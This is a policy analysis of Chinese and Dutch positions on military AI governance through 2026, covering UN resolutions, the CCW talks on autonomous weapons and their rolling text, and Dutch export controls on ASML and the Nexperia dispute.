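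Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, gave more specific reasons for the refusal. According to Geopolitechs's summary, Jin said China found "responsible use" too vague, saw nothing in the text to offset the lead of countries that had started early, and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance. Jin added that China was catching up fast in military AI and needed room to develop and deploy it.

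The last reason is the most convincing. Vague principles are easy to accept, as China had shown in The Hague, but a country that is catching up has an interest in avoiding limits that might preserve another country's lead. Jin wrote as a journalist, not for the foreign ministry, but a state newspaper is unlikely to print an explanation that the authorities reject.

### Three days in Geneva

The informal exchanges that the Assembly had ordered took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. They were open to all UN member and observer states, the Red Cross, companies, academics and campaign groups. Under the agenda, the UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), delegations had three minutes each for general remarks. Outside experts then introduced most of the 13 sessions before governments responded. The listed speakers included people from Tsinghua University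 in Beijing, the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, Microsoft and the Turkish company Havelsan.

Three sessions covered a military system's life from first design to withdrawal from service. Others dealt with AI's connections to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and with help for countries with little expertise. The organisers also asked participants what "responsibility" means in military AI. Russia, Iran and Mexico had all complained the previous autumn that nobody had defined "responsible". The meeting did not settle the question, and Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, wrote that it ended with more questions open than closed.

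The United States did not attend, so it could not respond to many participants' warnings about rushed decisions. This was a serious gap because American forces had just used the kind of software under discussion. Klare (2026) notes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the Maven Smart System helped them identify targets during US-Israeli airstrikes on Iran between February and April. Joris and colleagues add that Israel and most of the large technology companies in the military market took no active part.

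Joris and colleagues, who work for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, also criticised what the delegates chose to discuss. Most of the legal debate was about humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, but an army may build its systems in peacetime from face scans, phone records and other data about people's movements. The delegates largely treated such data as a neutral technical input, although human rights law already limits how governments may collect it. Officials who register a population's faces may break that law long before an army uses the register to find targets.

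This is a good argument for widening the talks, but doing so would lose the sponsors some support, and they have to decide how much they are willing to lose. India abstained on a paragraph of the 2025 resolution because it mentioned human rights law, and China and several other governments would not welcome a longer discussion of surveillance.

### What should come next

Governments in Geneva broadly agreed that the talks should continue but disagreed about what they should produce. Klare reports proposals for a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, for exchanges of information, and for a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure.

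States agreed more on the forum. Most wanted a new UN process, and many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious choice, according to Just Security. Any UN member can join such a group, which meets over a fixed period, often several years, and reports to the Assembly. Some governments wanted it to focus on a few subjects, such as measures to build confidence between rivals or the design of responsible systems.

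Russia still preferred the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes all UN members and decides by consensus. Moving military AI there would have given both Russia and the United States a veto. Earlier in the year the United States had objected to a discussion of emerging technologies in the commission, which forced it to meet only informally. Russia also said that any dialogue should include all the major powers, which was already impossible because the United States was absent.

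A working group would face the same choice over voting. If it could adopt recommendations by majority, the United States would almost certainly stay away and Russia might attend mainly to obstruct. Just Security suggested that a consensus rule could make both more willing to take part, because they could block whatever they disliked. But the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have had the same rule for years, and their record shows that a group working this way might achieve little.

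The timing was also awkward, because the First Committee would vote on any new process in October and early November, before a CCW review conference took up the future of the expert group on autonomous weapons from 16 to 20 November. Many governments wanted to know the outcome of the conference before committing themselves to a new process. Smaller delegations already struggled to attend all the UN's working groups on security. Kenya's announcement in Geneva that it would host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027 added another meeting, and showed that the sponsors were not planning to give up the summits for a UN process.

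### The Chinese and Dutch positions compared

China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, spoke on the first day. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) summarises the speech. Harry Verweij, the Dutch special envoy on AI, was on the agenda for the opening and the session on next steps. The Dutch government had already set out an approach in the First Committee in autumn 2025 that was close to Shen's on several points.

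Shen called the use of AI by armed forces an irreversible trend. The Dutch government had also treated it as a fact, and told the committee that AI could protect civilians and prevent wars "in the right hands" and do the opposite in the wrong ones. Neither government wanted armies to give up AI. The Dutch phrase could still cause disagreement, because export controls are also meant to keep technology out of the wrong hands, and China objects to being put in that category.

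Shen said that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control "at all times". The Dutch government asked for responsible design and use throughout a system's life, in line with international law. The Chinese wording is stricter but may cover less. A program that proposes targets may not count as a weapon system, so an army could comply with China's rule and still approve the program's proposals with almost no review. The Dutch wording covers such programs as well as weapons, but it doesn't say how thoroughly an officer must check the proposals. Neither government has proposed a rule that combines the broader Dutch scope with the stricter Chinese requirement.

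Shen also asked for the UN to play an appropriate role, and for a framework that is inclusive, based on consensus and open to all states. The Netherlands had proposed the exchanges as a "shared baseline" for later talks, according to the Dutch government's *UNGA 1C80 - General Statement*. Both countries therefore wanted the UN involved, though the Dutch saw it as one forum among several. They may disagree about consensus. If Shen meant broad support, the Dutch resolutions already had it, but if Shen meant that every state must consent, China could veto the outcome.

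In the rest of the speech, Shen appealed more generally for peace, justice, prudence and humanitarian principles, and recommended Xi Jinping's Global Governance Initiative, a programme for reforming international institutions, as a guide. The summary does not mention the usual request about absolute military advantage, though the speech may have included it.

China also used the meeting to accuse the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies, Just Security reports. It had taken a similar line in March, when journalists asked the Chinese defence ministry about reports that the US Department of War was pressing companies to allow unrestricted military use of their AI. The ministry's spokesperson, Jiang Bin, replied that weapon systems must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).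 The dispute inside the United States had made it easy for China to present itself as the more careful power.

China supported a new UN process as the next step, but Just Security expected China to be cautious about moving quickly towards anything that might limit its military advantages.

### The Dutch AI strategy of July 2026

In July the Dutch government sent parliament an international strategy on AI. Tom Berendsen, who would sign the statement with Wang Yi four months later, was one of the three ministers responsible. In the official summary, the government promises diplomacy in Brussels and elsewhere, new coalitions, and more AI capacity and infrastructure in Europe. The summary contains no specific commitment on the governance of military AI. Its closest reference is to "defence innovation", as one of the ways AI could strengthen security.

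The summary doesn't name China either. It refers to working with "like-minded" partners to protect shared values and reduce Europe's dependence on a few foreign suppliers, and warns that hostile states can use AI for cyberattacks and disinformation. China is not like-minded in this sense, and the Netherlands could hardly build the proposed coalitions around it. The strategy does include investment in diplomats' knowledge of AI to support "substantive dialogue with partners". That phrase is broad enough to include talks with Beijing, but the strategy doesn't commit to any.

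The strategy therefore did not obviously lead to a joint text with China on military AI. The text had more to do with Dutch work at the UN, where a resolution needs votes from governments of every kind.

Some people in Beijing doubted that Europe mattered much to the governance of military AI. Yang's South China Morning Post report, *Machine warfare is coming*, covered a discussion at Tsinghua University in mid-2026, where Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army, argued that China and the United States should lead in making the rules and not wait for Europe. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, thought a global convention unrealistic for the time being but saw broad agreement on three principles: humanitarian law applies to weapons with AI, humans must keep control over the use of force, and AI should stay out of nuclear command and control.

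### China and the United States in September

In September, China and the United States publicly disagreed about AI governance. On 16 September the Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun, opened the Xiangshan Forum, China's annual security conference in Beijing, by calling for countries to consult one another on the subject. The Straits Times reported that Dong wanted more risk assessment, more sharing of experience and new rules, but also offered military equipment and technology to countries that needed them. The United States, which usually sends low-level representatives, sent a Pentagon official responsible for China policy. At the UN Security Council later that month, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China's representative, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation. According to the Russian technology site CNews, Fu said the opposing view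 served some major powers' attempt to preserve their lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead. That aim is close to the pursuit of advantage that China has asked countries to renounce since 2021. The two governments still had talks planned in New York that month, with AI on the agenda.

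### The third resolution

The Netherlands and South Korea returned to the First Committee in October with a third resolution. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), on the South Korean government's website Korea.net, reports that the UN had adopted it by 2 November, which on that date can only mean the committee's vote. The UN has separate texts on autonomous weapons and nuclear command, so Korea.net's description of the resolution as the UN's only one on the military use of AI is true only if those are excluded.

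Korea.net links the resolution to a "structured dialogue", a term with no fixed meaning at the UN. It suggests planned meetings on agreed subjects, which would go further than three days of informal exchanges, but it is not the usual name for the open-ended working group that many governments had favoured in Geneva. A format between the two would have made sense while the future of the talks on autonomous weapons was still undecided.

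China probably voted in favour again and the United States probably did not, judging by their earlier votes and their conduct in Geneva. These inferences are uncertain because a resolution that creates a lasting process places greater demands on governments than one that orders a report.

The choice of forum was still under discussion after the committee finished. Oh reported in *S. Korea, U.N. discuss N. Korean nuclear issue, military AI* that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, met South Korea's vice foreign minister, Jeong Yeon-doo, in Seoul in November to discuss the committee's results. At the conference there, Nakamitsu named finding appropriate forums for dialogue as one of the priorities.

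The full Assembly was due to vote on the committee's texts in early December, according to UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026). By 4 December it had adopted at least one of them, a Chinese resolution on the peaceful use of technology, the state broadcaster CGTN reported. The Assembly usually handles these drafts together, so the resolution on military AI has probably passed too, or will soon.

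When its own text was adopted, China's foreign ministry criticised barriers in science and technology. Access to technology divides the UN much more than military AI does. That autumn, the Assembly's economic committee passed a Russian resolution on AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, CNews reported. The resolution excluded military uses but called for wider access for developing countries, and Western governments objected to its passages on sharing technology. The first two Dutch–South Korean resolutions won much wider support partly because they left that subject out.

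The table shows where the three governments stood on each text about military AI in general, up to the statement by Wang and Berendsen.

| Text | China | Netherlands | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed, as host | Endorsed |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Endorsed, as co-host | Endorsed |
| Resolution 79/239, December 2024 | In favour | In favour, as sponsor | In favour |
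| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | In favour (committee vote) | In favour, as sponsor | Against |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Third resolution, First Committee, autumn 2026 | Vote not confirmed; "yes" likely | Sponsor | Vote not confirmed; "yes" unlikely |
| China–Netherlands statement, 25 November 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Not a party |

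## Talks on autonomous weapons under a Dutch chair, up to November 2026

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador in Geneva, was chairing the CCW expert group on autonomous weapons while the Netherlands was sponsoring resolutions on military AI in New York. China, Russia and the United States could each block anything in the group, but it agreed on a text in September 2026. In November a conference of the CCW's 128 parties set aside two more years to develop an instrument, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

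### The mandate and the chair

The CCW's parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2013. They held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 before setting up a formal group, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By 2019 the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles did not settle whether states needed new rules.

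In November 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The elements would be the main provisions of a future text, such as its definition, bans and duties. The instrument could be a treaty or only a political declaration. Leaving the form open put off the main dispute until 2026 and allowed the United States and Russia, which prefer national guidelines, to work on the same paragraphs as governments that wanted a treaty.

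The group works by consensus, so its chair cannot outvote anyone, but he does choose the wording that delegations debate. As chair, in den Bosch combined the governments' proposals into a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years, and he also held many informal consultations. He later said that the text had moved delegations from political positioning to legal, military and technical questions, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

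The post probably also limited what the Dutch government could say on its own behalf. In September 2025, 42 parties declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Bruun and colleagues list France, Germany, Spain and Sweden among them but not the Netherlands, which most likely stayed out because other governments expect a chair to be neutral.

### The rolling text, part by part

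The 18 December 2025 version of the *Rolling text* by the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS, 2025) has five parts. A loitering munition is a good case to test them on. This type of drone circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose an officer sends one over a valley for an hour, with software that recognises tanks. It picks a tank and attacks without anyone's approval, but the officer can call it back until the final dive.

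The munition counts as an autonomous weapon because it can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even though the officer chose tanks as the type of target. It would still count if the tank turned out to be empty, since the drafters included weapons used only to damage objects. They added this point as a compromise over the word "lethal". Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word, while most states feared that it would exempt weapons that injure people or destroy equipment.

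The law of armed conflict applies fully to the development and use of autonomous weapons. Its duties fall on states and people rather than machines, so an officer cannot leave the weapon to judge whether a strike is lawful.

The drafters proposed banning the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. They would allow other autonomous weapons under conditions. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. The bans mostly repeat existing law, but the one on unforeseeable effects is useful for weapons that rely on software. For example, if a munition sometimes mistook tractors for tanks and nobody could tell when, an army could not lawfully send it over farmland.

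The phrase that governments argued about most is in this part: "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The drafters wrote that such judgement and control "is needed" to make sure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. They then listed measures that states should take to provide it:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command
- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
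- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission, including by learning during use
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- restrict it to military objects within a defined perimeter

In den Bosch had introduced the phrase to bring together states that wanted "meaningful human control" in every case and states that thought the degree of control needed depended on the situation. Most governments endorsed it. The United States objected that judgement and control were useful guidance but not existing legal requirements. India and Israel also had reservations, including about whether the phrase required control throughout design, deployment and use. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that humanitarian law already implies the requirement.

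The disagreement matters if an officer launches the munition without enough human control and it hits a tank. If human control is a legal duty, the officer has broken the law. If it is only a way of obeying the law, the officer has broken the law only if something else about the attack was unlawful.

States should also review a weapon's legality, test it in realistic conditions and train its users, both before and during its service. They should reduce bias in its data and guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. For the munition, this would mean checking whether it still recognises tanks in fog or under camouflage nets, and telling the officer when it does not.

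States and individuals remain responsible for their decisions throughout a weapon's life. Armies should provide controls that operators can understand, and states must have ways to investigate incidents that may have broken humanitarian law. If a munition struck an ambulance, the army could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software.

### What China would ban

China proposed its own division in August 2022, in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). An "unacceptable" autonomous weapon has five characteristics:

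- it carries enough explosive or other means to kill
- no human intervenes in it or controls it during the whole task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected

China said states could consider a legal ban on weapons with all five features. It named the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a model. States agreed to that ban before armies had put such weapons into wide use.

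The munition over the valley has only one of the five characteristics, lethality. The officer can intervene and recall it, it searches only for tanks, and its software does not change in flight. It also fits China's description of an "acceptable" weapon, which may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control, a person can suspend it at any time, and its use complies with humanitarian law. China would therefore permit a weapon that chooses which tank to destroy, and so which people to kill, without anyone approving the choice.

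Suppose the army removes the munition's radio link so that enemy jamming no longer matters. Nobody can then intervene or stop the munition after launch, which gives it three of the five characteristics. If it also learns to recognise new kinds of vehicle as it flies, and attacks some that its makers never intended, it has four. China's proposed ban still doesn't apply, because the munition distinguishes between targets, even if it does so badly. The ban would apply only if the munition attacked without distinguishing between targets, which humanitarian law already forbids.

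The ban is very narrow because it covers only weapons with all five characteristics. A commander has little use for a weapon that nobody can stop and that attacks friend and enemy alike, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting the ban. The list is also open-ended, since China wrote that the characteristics "include but [are] not limited to" these five. If a weapon must have every characteristic on the list, each addition would narrow the ban further.

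The versions without a radio link are not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend them, so they fall between China's two categories. The working paper does not explain how to treat them. China supports tiered regulation of acceptable weapons, but says that each country should choose its own measures according to its situation.

### What the Netherlands would ban and regulate

The most detailed Dutch proposal, from the same day, is a joint *Working paper* (2022) by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. It proposes outlawing lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulating other lethal weapons with autonomous functions. Because the paper reflects what the seven governments could agree on, it may not include everything the Netherlands wanted.

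This ban is narrow too. An officer chose the munition's target type, launched it and can recall it, so it is not completely outside human control. Even without the radio link, an army could argue that the officer exercised control before the launch. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* noted that the two-track proposals had become similar in form but still differed over which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate.

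The conditions for permitted weapons are much more demanding than China's. Before the launch, engineers would have to test the munition's reliability, and lawyers would have to review it. The officer would need to understand it well enough to predict its behaviour and explain it afterwards. Someone would have to set limits on the area and time of the attack, and a human would have to approve any substantial change to the mission. The version that learns to attack new kinds of vehicle would meet this last condition only if a person approved each new kind.

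The seven governments were, however, more lenient than China on recall. They asked for communication links and the ability to deactivate a weapon when necessary, "unless technically not feasible", an exception that is absent from China's definition of an acceptable weapon. An army could use it for a munition designed to fly through jamming.

| Version of the munition | China's five characteristics | Under China's proposal | Under the joint European proposal |
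|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts tanks; officer can recall it | One | Acceptable, if its use is lawful | Permitted under conditions |
| Hunts tanks; nobody can recall it | Three | Not banned, but not "acceptable" | Possibly permitted, if recall is not technically feasible |
| Also learns new target types in flight | Four | Not banned, but not "acceptable" | Not permitted unless a human approves the changes |
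| Also attacks anything it meets | Five | Banned | Banned, as unable to comply with humanitarian law |

The Dutch government has since asked for rules that do not depend on a particular technology. In autumn 2025 it told the First Committee that autonomous capabilities were a military necessity, but that states needed clear measures where existing law was not enough. In Geneva, it and ten other European governments argued in a paper on the "human element" that the human involvement required by law depends on how an army uses the weapon. This position is close to in den Bosch's term "context-appropriate", and gives an officer more freedom when using a weapon over an empty valley than over a town.

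### The last sessions, March to September 2026

According to the women's peace organisation WILPF (2026), the number of states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the rolling text rose from more than 40 to more than 70 during the session of 2 to 6 March, after a group of African states joined them. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft of the final report in July.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) described the draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations but called for two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, because software would struggle to recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The second was to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers can be a lawful target,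 but may be back in civilian use by the time the weapon strikes. The munition that targets only tanks would meet both conditions, unlike a version that targets people with rifles.

The group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. On 3 September, in den Bosch presented a revised draft that left out an earlier paragraph on manufacturing. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he said he removed it because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had. South Korea was ready to accept the draft as it stood. Switzerland called it the minimum for moving forward, and Brazil said that weakening it further would be untenable.

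The group still weakened the text further. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes. The final version leaves out design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It refers only to humanitarian law, where earlier drafts referred to international law as a whole. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement in particular.

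The Dutch chair secured consensus partly by giving up wording on predictability and reliability that the Dutch government supported. The Netherlands had asked for both in 2022, and the ICRC had found them in the draft only a month earlier. They were meant to ensure that an officer knew what a munition would probably do. In den Bosch pointed out afterwards that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. This gives engineers a less exact standard to test against.

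The wording on human control also changed. Delegations discussed a new version, "control and human judgment", which Greece accepted although it preferred the earlier one, according to a United Nations transcript. The final report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, but Turkey stated for the record that this created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, and that the text should not become a step towards a treaty.

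The characterization held up better. On the last day, according to another United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that it depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers intended. A munition that could strike only the column of tanks an officer had picked out would fall outside it, but one that can search a valley for any tank is covered, even if its manufacturer sells it for attacking columns.

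The delegates "stopped the clock" on Friday evening, a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline without officially changing the date. This is why in den Bosch dated the agreement 4 September, while others reported it on the 5th. Berendsen announced the agreement that Saturday, calling it an important step in regulating autonomous weapons and mentioning the Dutch chair's role, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

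### What governments wanted next

The report recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Governments began to argue about this at a preparatory meeting the following week.

Russia wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Its delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans, thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm in war, and said each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Austria replied in effect that another mandate to discuss would solve nothing, and asked for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Britain wanted progress within the CCW that could win broad support.

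In a short statement, China welcomed the report, praised the Dutch chair's "tremendous effort" and supported the continued development of rules under the convention. It hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" but did not say whether that should be a mandate to negotiate a treaty, which left it able to support almost any compromise.

Chinese officials have been a little more definite elsewhere. Meng Xiangqing led China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, in May 2026. He said that China opposed lethal intelligent weapons without human control. According to Global Times' *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons*, he also said that China supported a legally binding instrument "when conditions are mature", though China has not said what would make them mature.

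### The Review Conference, 16 to 21 November 2026

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November, after talks through the night. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Russia had also drawn out the talks to prevent stricter limits.

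The parties agreed instead that the expert group would spend two years developing an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal status, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

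The group must now develop an instrument, which is more than the continued discussion Russia had asked for in September but less than the negotiating mandate that Austria and the others wanted. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that, that autumn, 163 states in the First Committee had called for negotiations. In Geneva, that majority could not overrule the few governments that refused.

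The reports on the conference do not list China as either an opponent or a sponsor of a treaty mandate. Like every other party, China could have blocked the two-year compromise but did not. The Netherlands was not one of the seven sponsors either, though in den Bosch had promised in September to support the next stage, both as outgoing chair and on behalf of the Dutch government. Neither country's final position on a binding treaty is clear from this outcome.

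### How much the two positions overlap

China and the Netherlands agree on where the talks should take place. China's *Working paper* (2025) called the CCW the most appropriate forum for autonomous weapons, and the joint European paper had said much the same three years earlier. Both governments would ban some weapons and regulate others. Both want humans to remain in control and expect their armed forces to use autonomy. The *Working paper* also asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs", which is close to the Dutch phrase about military necessity.

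The two governments agree most closely on bans, where they have the least to give up. Neither would outlaw the munition over the valley, and a competent army would not want the weapons that both would outlaw. A joint Chinese–Dutch text against fully uncontrolled weapons would therefore be fairly easy to write and would have little effect on what either country buys.

China and the Netherlands differ much more over the weapons that armies do want. The Netherlands supported common conditions on testing, predictability and the limits of each mission. China would let each country choose its own measures, a position closer to Russia's than to that of the Netherlands. But China goes further than Russia in accepting that new rules, and eventually a binding instrument, may be necessary.

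China and the Netherlands may be closer than the 2022 papers suggest, because both have since accepted the September 2026 report, which includes shared measures on human control. But the report is non-binding, and Russia and the United States helped to weaken it, so China's acceptance doesn't show that it would accept the same measures in a treaty. The next two years should make this clearer. China could support a binding ban based on its five characteristics without giving up any useful weapon, but a protocol with the conditions in the joint European paper would require its army to show that an officer can predict what a weapon will do before launching it.

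## The dispute over chips and export controls, 2019 to November 2026

The Dutch and Chinese governments were quarrelling over chips even as their diplomats voted for the same UN resolutions. The Netherlands has restricted ASML's sales to China since 2019, partly because of American pressure. In 2025 it also intervened in Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. A new Dutch government began to repair relations in 2026, but by December the US Congress was close to passing a law that would leave the Netherlands little say over what ASML sells to China.

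### How older machines can make AI chips

Lithography machines use light to print circuits on silicon wafers. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines, so chipmakers can fit more of the transistors that AI processors need onto each chip. ASML is the only company that sells machines using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which are its most advanced. Its older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength. Asia Financial's *Dutch Set to Curb Exports of Key Chipmaking Machines to China* put ASML's share of the whole lithography market at more than 90% in 2023, and the price of a machine at up to $160 million.

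A factory can still make advanced chips on a DUV machine by exposing each wafer several times and printing part of the pattern each time. This takes longer, and every extra exposure adds a risk of misplacing a line. Only about 40% of the chips are usable, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). The factory therefore needs about twice as many wafers to make the same number of usable chips. SMIC, China's biggest chip manufacturer, nevertheless makes AI processors such as Huawei's Ascend 950 this way.

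ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that Chinese companies could use DUV machines for two more generations of chips, and possibly a third. He expected the results to get worse each time, until production made no economic sense (tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*). Poor economics may not deter a government that wants the chips for its armed forces. But there is probably a technical limit too. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the machines they have.

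Nobody can build a lithography machine that makes only civilian chips, because the same processor can run a translation service or a program that proposes targets to an officer. A government that wants to keep such chips from China's armed forces can therefore only make them scarcer for all of China.

### What the Netherlands restricted, and when

In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, reports that the machine contained too few American parts for the United States to block the sale under its own rules, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte. It also reports that American officials showed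 the Dutch an intelligence assessment, and that the export licence lapsed. ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

The Dutch government extended the restrictions to DUV machines in 2023. The United States had limited its own toolmakers' exports the year before and had spent months lobbying the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. In March, the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament in a letter that the government would put the most advanced DUV machines on a national control list for security reasons. The letter did not mention China or ASML. The resulting rule covered the NXT:2000 series and more sophisticated DUV models, though ASML could still apply for a licence to export these machines.

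That October the United States, acting alone, restricted two older DUV models, the 1970i and the 1980i, because they contained some American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, while ASML struggled to get licences from both governments. In September 2024 the Dutch government began to require its own licences for the two models, copying the relevant wording from the American rule. This gave the Netherlands back the power to decide on each machine. Reinette Klever, the trade minister at the time, said that technological developments had made these exports riskier.

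China's share of ASML's business grew after the 2023 rule. The figures below, taken from press reports on the company's results, are only roughly comparable because some cover equipment alone and others cover all sales, including maintenance.

| Period | China's share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 16% | All sales |
| 2022 | about 15% | Equipment sales |
| 2024 | about 40% | Equipment sales |
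| 2025 | 33% | All sales |
| January to September 2026 | 19% | All sales |

Chinese chipmakers had bought the DUV machines they could still get. IO+ puts their purchases between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion. The Hindustan Times cites an estimate that the stock of DUV machines in Chinese factories has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. Some of these machines make advanced chips. The controls kept China from getting the best machines, but not from building up a large stock of the next best. The prospect of tighter rules probably encouraged companies to buy early.

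ASML's sales to China are falling less steeply in 2026 than China's share of its business, because ASML is selling much more elsewhere. *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle* (Bakolia, 2026) reports that the company expects China to account for about 20% of its business in 2026, on total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion. That would be roughly €9 billion, compared with nearly €11 billion in 2025.

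### Nexperia, from the Dutch order to the November ruling

Nexperia makes simple chips in bulk for cars, phones and solar panels, not AI processors. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it. Nexperia's European factories, mainly in Germany and Britain, make the wafers. Its plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut the wafers into chips, then package and test them. Neither half can supply customers for long without the other.

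On 12 June 2025, American officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder, remained its chief executive. Court papers revealed the warning, according to DutchNews' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). On 30 September, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under a law on the availability of goods. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), Karremans accused Zhang of improperly moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company he controlled, and of planning to close or shrink the European sites later. Zhang denies the allegations.

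The order allowed Karremans to block decisions that could harm Nexperia's production or expertise. For a year, Nexperia and 30 of its entities could not change their assets, intellectual property, business or staff, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*. Karremans insisted that this was supervision and not a takeover, but many news reports described it as a seizure. The difference mattered less to Wingtech after a court took away its control of Nexperia the day after the order.

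On 1 October some of Nexperia's directors took the company to the Enterprise Chamber, the division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles disputes within companies. The court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a casting vote, and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. Three days later, China began requiring a licence for exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Slow and uncertain licensing led to shortages, and carmakers including Honda had to halt some production (The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*).

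A deal between the United States and China eased the dispute. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, their governments announced that companies could apply for exemptions from the Chinese controls. Exports partly resumed, and on 19 November Karremans suspended the order, though Nexperia still had to report any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites. Karremans also complained to parliament that governments should use export controls precisely and only on clear security grounds, which is much the same complaint that China makes about the Dutch controls on ASML.

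Suspending the order did not restore Wingtech's control, because the court's measures remained in force. According to Just Auto, Wingtech appealed on 26 November 2025, objecting that the court had made its decisions in a single day and that the Dutch state had taken part. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs confirmed in another letter to parliament that the state had supported the directors' requests. It maintained that the minister's order, which served the public interest, was separate from the court case, which served the company's.

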